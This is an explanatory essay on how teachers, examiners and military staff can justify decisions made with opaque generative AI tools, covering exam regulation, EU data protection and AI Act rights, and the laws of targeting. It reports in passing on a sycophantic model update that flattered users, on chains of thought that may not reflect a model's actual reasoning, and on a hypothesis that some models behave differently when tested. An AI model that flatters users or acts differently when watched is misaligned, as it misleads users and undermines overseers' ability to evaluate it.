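# Justifying decisions made with opaque AI tools in education and the armed forces

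## What makes generative AI tools opaque to their users

Generative AI tools are programs that produce new text, images or other content in response to a typed prompt. Most of those used in classrooms and offices, including ChatGPT, the best known, run on large language models. These models have learned from an enormous body of text how to continue the text they receive. Teachers, examiners, intelligence analysts and military planners now use generative AI tools in work that leads to decisions about other people. A tool is opaque when the people who use it, or the people its output affects, cannot find out how it produced that output. Such a system is often called a black box, because people can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow what happens in between.

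In education, teachers mark essays and comment on them, examiners apply mark schemes to the work of candidates they will never meet, and panels decide whether students cheated. *Principles of AI use in marking*, Williamson's working paper for England's exams regulator Ofqual, describes marking as expert judgement that is hardest to apply consistently when students can answer a question in many ways. Ofqual's rules do not allow AI alone to set a student's mark, so a tool used under them has to work alongside a person, for instance by checking marks that examiners have already given.

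In an armed force, an analyst condenses a stack of reports into a one-page summary, planners compare routes and supplies, and a targeting team judges whether a building is a military objective. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (Carroll, 2026), an essay on an Australian Defence website, lists uses of AI in logistics, planning, surveillance and wargaming, and treats targeting as perhaps the most controversial. One of its examples, the US Project Maven, identifies objects in drone footage and does not write prose. Military discussions of opacity are often about this kind of image recognition. But image recognition systems and generative tools both rely on deep neural networks, and much of what makes one opaque also makes the other opaque.

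In both professions, the tool normally serves as a decision-support system, which supplies information or a recommendation while a person formally decides. That person usually has no training in machine learning and no access to the model's internals.

### How a language model turns a prompt into text

The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through many layers of calculation. In each layer, a mechanism called attention compares every token with the others and blends their numbers, giving more weight to the ones that score as relevant, so "bank" gets different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. After the last layer, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation to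 get the next. A 300-word comment on an essay takes several hundred rounds.

No step in that loop applies a rule about good essays or hostile vehicles. Some products first search for documents and add them to the prompt, but the model still continues the text in the same way. The probability attached to a token, which Williamson compares to "lexical confidence", measures how likely that token is to come next, not how likely the finished sentence is to be true.

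The scores depend on a vast set of numbers called parameters. Most of these are weights, which set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Engineers do not choose the parameters one by one. A later stage of training rewards some kinds of answer and penalises others. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters and were trained on trillions of words, according to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026).

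*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary clinic that uses a readable rule to decide which chest-pain patients to send quickly to a heart specialist. An abnormal heart trace adds 1 point, a raised blood marker called troponin adds 1, age over 65 adds half a point, and a clear non-cardiac cause subtracts 1. Patients with 2 points or more are sent to the specialist. A 70-year-old with an abnormal trace and no troponin result yet has 1.5 points and waits. When the result comes back raised, the total becomes 2.5, and everyone in the room can see which fact changed the decision. The clinic also has a chatbot that gives a recommendation with reasons, but when a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed, it answers that this depends on the overall picture.

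A language model contains no rule like "raised troponin adds 1". The effect of any one word is spread across a huge number of weights, and each weight affects a huge number of outputs. Even if a supplier published every weight, a reader could not find the reason for a student's mark in them. Researchers have made some progress in identifying what patterns inside a model represent, but *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* judges these methods costly, hard to turn into practical advice, and far from ready for everyday use.

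*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the difficulty of knowing how a trained model makes a given prediction from that of knowing how training produced the model. Researchers also poorly understand the training process, because small differences at the start can have large effects later and each adjustment affects the next. A complete training history would therefore not settle why, for example, a marking tool favours long introductions.

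Many current models also produce intermediate reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. They generate this text token by token, the same way they generate the answer. It may not match what actually led to the answer, even though it reads like a record of the working.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

One cause is deliberate. Software that always took the highest-scoring token would tend to produce flat text, so most tools make a weighted random draw instead. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

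P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose a comment on an essay has reached "The argument is" and only three continuations are in play: "clear" with a score of 2, "sound" with 1 and "weak" with 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 they become 87%, 12% and 2%. Even then, a teacher who runs the prompt a hundred times should expect to see "weak" once or twice, and the sentences after it will continue from there.

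At a temperature of zero, a language model should always choose the most likely token, so repeating a prompt should produce the same output. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this output as deterministic in theory, but in practice it often varies. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that at temperature zero gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave different outputs to repeated prompts roughly a quarter of the time, and llama3.1-8b, a small model from Meta, did so less than a tenth of the time. Both models are now old and these rates are a poor guide to newer systems, but they show that the effect exists.

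The same prompt can produce different output partly because computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum. A provider's server processes many customers' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) recounts how Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab traced much of the variation to this effect. The possible next tokens therefore get slightly different scores depending on who else is using the service. If two tokens are nearly tied, the model can select a different one, and all the later text follows from that selection. An institution that runs a model on its own machines and fixes the batch size and other settings can get repeatable output, which is one practical reason for a defence ministry or a large university to consider doing so.

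The model can also change between uses. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. A teacher who asked for comments on half of a class's essays before that weekend and the other half during it may have used two different models under the same name, and the second set of comments may well have been kinder.

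Users rarely have a way to notice smaller changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to look for them. Every hour, the team sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the connection points through which other software reaches a model, at 10 providers, and recorded the probabilities of the first token returned. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints and 7 providers, but none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The changes are only suspected because the method cannot tell a new model from new hardware, and no provider confirmed a specific change. Of the providers the team contacted, two never replied and two declined to give details, one of them adding that it makes changes regularly. Someone who has to defend an output months later therefore cannot count on a saved prompt to produce the same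 answer again.

### Burrell's three sources of opacity

A tool may be opaque to its users because the supplier hides how it works or because nobody knows. John Danaher's *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016) summarises an article from the same year in which the scholar Jenna Burrell traced opacity to secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of the model itself. Each calls for a different remedy, but people who demand "transparency" often have only secrecy in mind.

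Some AI tools are opaque because companies keep their workings secret, either to protect a trade secret or because people who knew the details could game the system. An exam board might license a marking tool whose supplier will not disclose which essays it learned from or what hidden instructions accompany each prompt. An army analyst might use a summarising tool whose test results she is not cleared to see. Disclosure removes this kind of opacity. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of COMPAS, a statistical tool that some US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Its method is a trade secret, but a reviewer with statistical training could assess it if the company disclosed it. However, *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) points out that secrecy can be hard to undo and that in some cases nobody would want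 to undo it, which is plainly true of much military work. As a compromise, Danaher proposes appointing auditors to inspect the system on the public's behalf. For armed forces, inspectors with the right clearance look like the more realistic form of openness.

A tool can be opaque because its users lack the technical knowledge to understand the information they have about it. A head of department may receive the supplier's validation report but not know the statistic it uses to measure agreement between markers. An intelligence officer may have the full test documentation for a translation tool but be unable to tell whether the test material resembles the dialect in his intercepts. Training removes this kind of opacity, or at least enough of it for the job, and so does a colleague who can explain the material. Danaher also suggests coding lessons in schools, but these would be slow to help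 people already in these jobs.

A generative AI model can be too complex to explain even for people with full access to it. A university could own a model, hold all its weights and employ a professor of machine learning, and still be unable to tell a student from those weights why her essay got 14 and not 15. Wood and Rebera's *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives a military example, in which a recognition system flags an unarmed person as a threat and its users could not have predicted the error. The paper adds that a competent expert is often no better placed than a layperson, because there are too many connections to inspect and because developers may retrain a model every few weeks or months, before anyone can finish reviewing the old one. *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes Burrell, who describes the problem as a mismatch with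 "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

Neither disclosure nor training removes this last kind of opacity. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* proposed building explanations into the systems, but it dates from 2018, before today's chatbots. Rost suspects that disclosure does little for the most capable models, some of which behave differently when they are being tested. This is a hypothesis based on six cases that he rated alone. The only sure remedy is Danaher's, which is to redesign the system so that it does not depend on an unreadable model. This is possible in marking. Williamson describes older scoring engines that use features their designers choose, that experts can interpret completely, and that always give the same answer the same mark. However, designers have to build and train such an engine for its particular task, and a general-purpose chatbot is attractive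 because it avoids that work.

Most users face all three kinds of opacity at once: their own lack of technical knowledge, suppliers' secrecy, and the complexity of the tools. Even if every supplier published everything, most teachers and officers could not read it, and the few who learned to would still face the complexity of the tools.

### Explanation and justification

An explanation here is an account of how or why the model produced an output. A model is interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to follow how each input changes the output, as with the clinic's points. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) uses "explainability" for secondary methods that account for the outputs of models too complex to follow in this way. An account produced after the output is a post hoc explanation, whether it comes from a separate program or the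 model itself. Williamson warns that these words have no fixed meaning across the literature, so a supplier's claim that its product is "explainable" may mean very little.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what caused the output and plausible if it sounds convincing. It can be one without the other. For example, "this essay scored higher because it was longer" might be faithful but would not convince most students. Language models easily produce plausible text, and *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that most users cannot tell the resulting rationales from genuine reasoning.

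A justification consists of the reasons, facts and procedure that make a decision defensible, whatever happened inside the model. Two invented cases show how much it can differ from an account of how the model produced its output.

A history teacher runs an essay through a tool, which suggests 14 out of 20 and gives no reasons. She then reads the essay against the published mark scheme. Two passages meet the standard for analysis, but the student never assesses the reliability of his sources, and the scheme caps the mark at 14 for that omission. A colleague who has seen neither mark also gives the essay 14. When the student appeals, the teacher shows him the passages and the criterion. She doesn't know why the model produced that number, but she doesn't need to, because the same grounds would justify the mark if she had never used the tool.

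A staff officer asks a generative AI tool whether a warehouse holds munitions. The output is "probably", followed by three well-organised paragraphs about trucks arriving at night, guards on the gate and a likeness to earlier depots. He pastes them into the target file. An investigator later asks which report mentions the trucks, and none does. The explanation was fluent but gave nobody a fact to check. Even if the officer had received a faithful explanation of the output, such as that the district's name in his prompt pushed the score towards "probably", he would still have had no reason to strike the building.

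Carroll worries that if commanders cannot explain how an AI system reached its conclusion, the standards of accountability that military ethics requires will suffer. This worry is sound when the output is the only reason to act, but much weaker when people have reasons of their own. In Wood and Rebera's case, the operator looks at the footage, sees that the flagged person carries no weapon, and can defend leaving him alone without knowing what went wrong in the software. Decisions are harder to justify when checking by hand is impossible. An analyst who uses a model to sift 40,000 intercepted messages cannot read them all, and neither can her commander. She can check the messages the model picked out, but she has to defend her reliance on the tool to justify leaving the rest unread.

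## What educators and military staff have to justify, and to whom

Anyone who plans to use a generative tool in a decision should first find out who can demand reasons for that decision and what kind of reasons they need, because the same record rarely satisfies everyone. A student who appeals against a mark wants to know what her essay lacked. An exam regulator wants to know whether a board marks fairly across thousands of scripts. An investigator of an air strike wants to know what information the commander had and what he did to check it.

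Education and the armed forces also differ in who can demand a justification. Students have legal rights and can often take a complaint outside their institution. People affected by a military operation usually cannot demand a justification, so officers answer mainly to superiors, military lawyers and investigators with access to secret material.

### Exam boards in England

Ofqual regulates about 240 exam boards and other awarding organisations, which together issue about 11 million certificates a year. In September 2023 it told them all that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explained that the rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency in how AI awards marks could make results unfair. A more transparent tool would therefore not by itself satisfy the regulator, because even a fully explained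 mark could lack human judgement. Williamson describes the ban as covering AI as the "sole or primary marker" but does not say how much human involvement would be enough.

The ban does not cover software that follows marking tables set by human experts and cannot adapt beyond them, because Ofqual does not count it as AI. In December 2023, Ofqual told boards that relying on AI alone to supervise a remote exam would probably break the rules too.

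Some of an exam board's duties concern the qualification as a whole. Ofqual's handbook requires boards to secure, as far as possible, validity (the result reflects what the exam is meant to measure), reliability, comparability, manageability and minimal bias. Williamson adds that assessors must understand the criteria that separate one student's result from another's, and apply them accurately and consistently. A board needs results from many scripts to show that it meets these requirements, because an explanation of how a tool arrived at one mark provides almost no evidence that it does.

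Other duties concern the individual script. The INGOTs' *Regulatory Conditions*, one awarding organisation's record of its compliance with Ofqual's rules, reproduces a condition that marking must take into account all admissible evidence the learner generated in the assessment. A generative tool can easily break this condition without anyone noticing. The scanner may drop a page, the model may misread a hand-drawn graph, or a long answer may exceed the software's length limit. If a page is dropped or an answer is too long, the model never receives the missing material, so no explanation of its reasoning would reveal the problem. Comparing the original script with the text that reached the model would show what was missing.

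If a school challenges a GCSE or A level mark, the exam board has to decide whether there was a marking error, and Ofqual's *GCE qualification level guidance* explains how. There was no error if a marker could reasonably have given that mark on the evidence and the mark scheme, even if another examiner would have preferred a different one. The useful evidence is therefore the script, the mark scheme and the marker's reasons for applying the scheme to the script as they did.

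### Academic judgement in universities

Students in England and Wales who have exhausted their university's own procedure can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). The Higher Education Act 2004 bars the OIA from considering a complaint "to the extent that it relates to matters of academic judgment", so a student can't complain to it that an essay marked 58 deserved 68.

Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), by the higher education commentator Jim Dickinson, argues that universities could lose this protection by letting AI mark students' work. The OIA defines academic judgement as judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential, and a judgement does not qualify merely because an academic made it. Dickinson reasons that the protection depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed a view.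 A student who cannot dispute that view can still dispute whether anyone formed one, because that is a question of fact, and the OIA can examine facts and procedural fairness.

An OIA case summary from July 2025 illustrates how such a dispute might go. An MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation, which the university denied. The OIA considered it reasonable to rely more on the marker's own description of the marking than on the result of an AI detection tool. The university won because its marker could describe how they had marked the work. The marker's account would have helped the university much less if they had pasted the dissertation into a chatbot and approved the result.

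Dickinson's argument is a prediction, and I would not expect the exemption to vanish as completely as his title suggests.

The mark an essay deserves is a matter for expert opinion even if no expert has given one, so the OIA would probably tell the university to have an academic mark the work properly rather than mark it itself. Doing that for a whole year group would take up the time the university adopted AI to save. The university's best protection is a marker who read the work, reached a view and kept notes showing it.

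### Automated decisions under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that software makes with their personal data. It covers exams because the Court of Justice of the European Union held in the 2017 Nowak case that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, but with safeguards, such as the chance to contest the decision before a human. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

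These rules may still apply to a university even if a tutor has to click "approve". In the SCHUFA case of 2023, a German credit agency produced scores and banks made the lending decisions. The court held that the score itself was an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a marking tool whose suggestions tutors almost always accept.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the court explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but providing a complex formula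 would not, because the customer could not understand it. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

This comes closer than any other rule here to requiring an explanation of the model. A company can comply for a credit score with a modest number of inputs, but for a language model, stating "the principles actually applied" amounts to giving a faithful explanation, which nobody can reliably do at present. A university that lets a model decide marks alone therefore probably takes on a duty it cannot meet. It mostly avoids the problem if its academics really decide the marks.

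UK law has since diverged. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that permit more automated decisions, subject to safeguards. How they apply depends on whether there was "meaningful human involvement", which at an English university again depends on what the marker did.

### The EU AI Act's right to explanation

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses. In education, Annex III of the Act lists systems that decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess the level of education someone should receive, or watch for cheating in tests. Euronews (2025) gives evaluating school exams as a typical example. But Article 6 exempts some systems that perform a narrow or preparatory task, or that look for deviations in decisions people have already made. A tool that flags unusual marks for a second look might be exempt, but one that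 proposes the marks probably would not be. The European Commission published draft guidelines on this classification in May 2026 and must publish final ones by August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations base on a high-risk system's output (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

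That wording does not require an account of the model's weights. A university could reply that the tool suggested 55, that the tutor read the essay and raised the mark to 58, and that ignoring a major objection kept the essay from a higher mark. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, says that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. The university's reply would meet that requirement, because the student can check whether she discussed the objection. If the tutor simply accepted the 55, the main element of the decision is the tool's output, and the university has no useful explanation to add.

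The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. According to an AlgoSoc opinion piece written shortly before the Act's adoption, this makes its added value questionable if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation, but the new right can still be useful. One reason to agree is that Article 86 covers decisions taken "on the basis of" an AI output, including those where a person has the last word. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions are harder to apply to decisions of that kind.

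It is less clear when students can start to use the right. An amending law of July 2026, known as the Omnibus and published on EUR-Lex, postponed the rules for high-risk uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but it did not postpone Article 86. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed. A student could argue that Annex III already lists exam marking, and her university could answer that no system is legally high-risk yet. The university's argument seems stronger, but answering her request would be safer than relying on that argument, and usually not much work.

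If a supplier put a system on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A private college could in principle use an unchanged tool indefinitely without having to follow the rules, although generative products rarely stay unchanged for long.

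The Omnibus also softened the duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their staff's AI literacy but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A head of department therefore cannot assume from this duty that a colleague who uses the tool understands its limits.

Article 2(3) of the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor uses them, and the Omnibus left that exclusion unchanged. A military academy that marks cadets' essays with a commercial tool is a borderline case, because the same product would be high-risk at a civilian university.

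### A due process case from Houston

The United States has no federal equivalent of these European rights. But when a public body makes the decision, people can invoke the constitutional guarantee of due process, which includes a fair chance to contest the loss of something like a protected job.

Houston's school district used a statistical system called EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and a low EVAAS score could contribute to a teacher's dismissal. The software company SAS kept the method secret, so teachers could not recalculate their scores to check for errors in the data or the code. The teachers claimed that this denied them due process, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court allowed the claim to go to trial. The parties settled later that year, before a trial, and the ruling does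 not bind other courts.

The court did not require SAS to publish its code. It reasoned that if a public body's reliance on a secret algorithm violates due process, the remedy is to end the reliance and leave the trade secret intact. That puts the burden on the institution that chose the tool, because any right a supplier has to keep its algorithm secret does not entitle a school district to dismiss people on the basis of it.

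An expert with the code and the data could have repeated the EVAAS calculation, but might not get the same output twice from a hosted language model. A district that dismissed a teacher based on a chatbot's assessment of her lessons would have even less evidence to show a court, unless it also had an observer's notes or other grounds she could dispute.

### The duties of those who plan an attack

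In the armed forces, the strictest duties apply to attacks. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, places them on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Article 57 requires them to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, not civilians or civilian objects. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. If it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, they must cancel or suspend the attack. The United States, Israel and India have not joined the treaty, but the duty to verify targets is widely accepted as customary law, which also binds them.

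The article does not require anyone to explain a model. In the invented warehouse case, the staff officer's problem is that he verified nothing. The tool's "probably" may have been a good reason to check the warehouse, but he still had to check it. If doubt remains, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that a building that normally serves civilians, such as a house or school, is not being used for military action.

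"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the time available. AI tools can shorten that time. The New Indian Express reported in March 2026 that Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, a deputy chief of India's army, had described systems that recommend strikes within seconds. A commander under fire may have no chance to check such a recommendation. But if a force adopted a tool for its speed and could have waited for a second drone pass, its claim that checking was not feasible is weak.

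Courts consider what an attacker could have foreseen as well as the result of the attack. In the Galić case of 2003, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. An officer therefore needs a record of what he knew at the time. Rerunning a prompt in an AI tool a year later would not provide that record, particularly if the supplier has changed the model.

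Article 36 imposes an earlier duty. A state adopting a new weapon, means or method of warfare must "determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" (quoted in Wood, 2024, *Explainable AI in the military domain*). The state's own lawyers and engineers ask the questions at this stage, and they need to know how the system behaves under realistic conditions, where it fails, and which version they are reviewing.

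It is debatable whether a language model that summarises intelligence counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare. If it does not, Article 36 requires no review, but a careful ministry would still test the model because its summaries may shape an attack as much as a guidance system does.

### What armed forces have promised about AI

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. One of them, "traceable", calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and for methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit. The 2023 version of the department's Directive 3000.09 applies the principles to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because the directive covers weapons, it offers little guidance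 to an analyst who uses a chatbot for summaries.

These commitments became less certain in January 2026, when the department issued an AI strategy that put speed first. The strategy called for "any lawful use" terms in contracts with AI suppliers and for a way to waive internal requirements that no statute imposes. It did not itself cancel Directive 3000.09 or the ethical principles, but both are department policy, which the department can relax far more easily than a treaty or customary rule. For an American officer, the duty to verify targets is therefore firmer than either policy.

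NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle of "explainability and traceability", which calls for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review and validation. The UK's JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, implements an earlier set of principles. One of these requires that relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that the systems be designed to make this possible.

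Each of these policies relies on the word "appropriate". Some flexibility is sensible because an engineer, a lawyer and a watch officer need different kinds of understanding, but it leaves the officer without a clear minimum. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, asks whether a commander needs to know how each node of a system connects to the others, and what level of understanding would make the commander clearly accountable. She expects armed forces to prefer voluntary measures that give operators a general grasp of a system without settling accountability in detail.

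Marijan also distinguishes internal transparency, which is what a force's own personnel can know about a system, from external transparency, which allies, other states or the public would need. Armed forces are much more willing to offer internal transparency. Some of their reluctance to share more widely is legitimate, since details of a system could help an enemy corrupt its data or interfere with its operation. But secrecy also leaves serious claims unresolved. Investigative reporters have described AI systems that Israel's armed forces used to generate targets in Gaza. Israel denies that it uses AI to select targets without human involvement, but it has released little information about how the systems work, so outsiders have no good way to assess the denial.

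Different military uses of AI need different treatment. Marijan notes that the main concerns for office functions such as recruitment are fairness, privacy and domestic employment law. An officer who screens applicants with AI has more in common with a university admissions tutor than with a targeting team.

### Whether the model itself must be explainable

Most of these rules concern the decision, the procedure or the system's general behaviour. Some educators and officers want more, and think nobody should rely on a model whose reasoning they cannot follow.

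The Council of Europe's *Transparency and Accountability*, part of a handbook on AI in education, says that when a system's recommendations about a child's learning could have long-term consequences, teachers and parents must be able to understand the reasoning behind them, "including the parameters used", and to evaluate and override them. It argues that people cannot give informed consent to an opaque system or contest what it decides. The handbook also says states have a duty to provide an effective remedy, such as an explanation, correction, reinstatement or compensation, when a system violates someone's rights.

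Taken literally, the handbook's requirement would rule out every large language model, since no parent could make sense of billions of parameters. The requirement may cover only the factors that a system considers, but no one can reliably list those for a language model either. The handbook's concern about contesting decisions is reasonable, but a parent can often contest a recommendation without a list of factors. If a tool recommends moving a child to a lower reading group, the parent can ask to see the child's reading, bring a teacher's assessment and demand that a person decide again.

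Shinghal made the same demand for the military. "The black box has to become a glass box," he said, and commanders have to become "technocrats" who understand what data a system uses and how it reaches a decision. But transparency would not be enough in his own example. A sensor detects movement in an area where the system expects only enemy troops, and the system recommends a strike. Its data does not show that civilians are being evacuated through the area. The commander prevents the mistake by asking what information the system lacks. A perfectly transparent model might help by showing him that it had assumed the figures were troops, but he would still have to learn about the evacuation from someone on the ground.

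Shinghal also pointed out that a commander who ignores the recommendation and loses the opportunity may have to answer for that. So officers need reasons for rejecting a recommendation as well as for following it, and "I could not verify it" should count as a reason for rejecting it.

Margaret Bearman and Rola Ajjawi take nearly the opposite view in *Learning to work with the black box* (2023), an article on university teaching. They define AI by its untraceable judgement, so on their account it always acts as a black box. They want students to learn the standards of quality that apply to the work and to practise using AI in particular contexts, rather than try to work out how it reaches its judgements. This approach suits marking well, because an examiner who knows what a good answer looks like can spot a bad mark without knowing how the tool produced it.

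But the article is about how to teach, not about what an institution owes a student. Its claim that AI must be a black box follows from how it defines AI, and would not cover a simple scoring rule that everyone can read. If a student appeals a failing grade, telling her to learn to live with ambiguity would not answer her appeal.

Wood argues more directly against overvaluing explanations in the military. He thinks they are useful mainly to the engineers who design a system or investigate its failures, while combatants need to predict when it will and won't work. Soldiers already use missiles that home in on radar emissions without being able to explain the electronics, and handlers work with military animals whose minds they cannot inspect. Wood thinks close, practised teamwork between people and machines improves safety more than explanations do. He also warns that explainability can become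 a formality and can make users think that mistakes are unlikely.

Wood's argument is persuasive for a weapon with a narrow task and stable behaviour, but less so for generative tools. A handler gets to know one dog over years, whereas a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, and the model behind it may change within days. Anyone who drops the demand for explanation on Wood's grounds has to require predictability instead, and many generative tools would have difficulty meeting that requirement. Wood also assumes that the forces involved are acting in good faith, which investigators cannot always do.

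A better objection to settling for defensible decisions is that some problems appear only across many decisions. For example, an essay might reasonably get either 13 or 14 out of 20. Suppose a tool tends to suggest 13 for students who write in a non-standard dialect and 14 for everyone else, and teachers tend to go along with it. Each mark is reasonable, and the teacher can point to passages that support it, but across a thousand scripts the students who write in the dialect still do worse. Similarly, an intelligence analyst might be able to justify looking into every person a tool flags but never learn which people it missed.

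Good reasons for each decision cannot reveal this kind of bias. Even a faithful explanation of a single output might not reveal it, because the dialect may change any one mark only slightly. Comparing many cases would reveal it. The objection is therefore a stronger argument for requiring evidence of how the tool behaves than for a right to see inside it, and the rules on validity and weapons review already favor such evidence.

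A decision can usually be defended without an explainable model if the person making it has their own grounds and somebody has tested the tool across many cases. When the output is the only ground, as with the tens of thousands of intercepted messages that no analyst can read, the tests alone have to justify relying on it. If the tests are also poor, the honest course is to treat the output as a lead, not as a reason to act.

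### Which evidence answers which question

| Audience | Question asked | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Student or parent | Why did this work get this mark? | The relevant passages, the criterion and the marker's reasons |
| Exam board or Ofqual | Did a person use judgement, consider the whole script and apply the criteria consistently? | The script, the exact text the tool received, the marker's notes and results from many scripts |
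| Office of the Independent Adjudicator | Did an academic form a view, and was the procedure fair? | Dated notes, the marker's own account and the university's marking policy |
| EU data protection authority or court | Did a person really decide? If not, how did the system use the data to reach the result? | A record of how often staff changed the tool's outputs; for automated decisions, an intelligible account of the procedure and principles |
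| Person who invokes Article 86 | What part did the AI play, and what were the main elements of the decision? | A plain description of the tool's role and the grounds for the decision |
| US court reviewing a public school's decision | Could the affected person check and contest the result? | Data and calculations that an expert can repeat, or independent grounds that the person can dispute |
| Commander | What supports this assessment, and what might be missing? | The original reports, conflicting information and the tool's known limits |
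| Weapons reviewer | Would using this system break the law in some or all circumstances? | Realistic tests of the version in use, including its failures |
| Military investigator or war crimes court | Did the people who planned the attack do everything feasible to verify the target? | The information they had at the time, the checks they made and the saved output |
| Parliament, allies or the public | Can outsiders trust the force's account? | Published test summaries, declassified findings or a report from a cleared independent inspector |

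## Choosing a tool: what the available explanation methods show

The choice of tool largely determines how much anyone can explain later. A teacher using a scoring rule with a few visible criteria can show a student how each one affected the mark. No current method can reliably recover that information from a general-purpose chatbot. Explanation methods can still reveal useful things about an opaque tool, such as a tendency to reward long answers, but most require skills or access that a school or a headquarters staff lacks.

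### Four kinds of marking system

Williamson's working paper, which Ofqual published in January 2026, compares four kinds of software that generate marks. The oldest is the feature-based engine described earlier. It uses a statistical procedure to work out how much each feature, such as range of vocabulary, should count, based on scripts that examiners have already marked. Automated essay scoring has long been used in the GRE, an American test for graduate applicants, and in TOEFL, a test of English.

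A neural network can also learn from marked scripts, but it derives its own features, which may mean nothing to a person. Alternatively, a developer can take a language model already trained on general text and train it further on marked scripts, which is called fine-tuning. A prompted generative model needs no marked scripts. It receives the mark scheme and the student's answer and writes a mark, as a chatbot would.

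| | Feature-based engine | Neural network trained on marked scripts | Fine-tuned language model | Prompted generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an expert follow how it reaches a mark? | Yes | No | No | No |
| What does it reward? | Features its designers choose | Unknown without investigation | Unknown without investigation | Unknown without investigation |
| Does the same script always get the same mark? | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
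| Can its builders specify all the training data? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Can it learn bias from human marking? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can it learn bias from other text? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The "yes" for feature-based engines in the first row applies to experts. A parent would learn little from a list of the 1,500 features an engine might use. Designers sometimes include the length of the answer as a feature because it brings the engine's marks closer to the examiners', even though the mark scheme gives no credit for length. With a feature-based engine, though, they know they have included it and can take it out.

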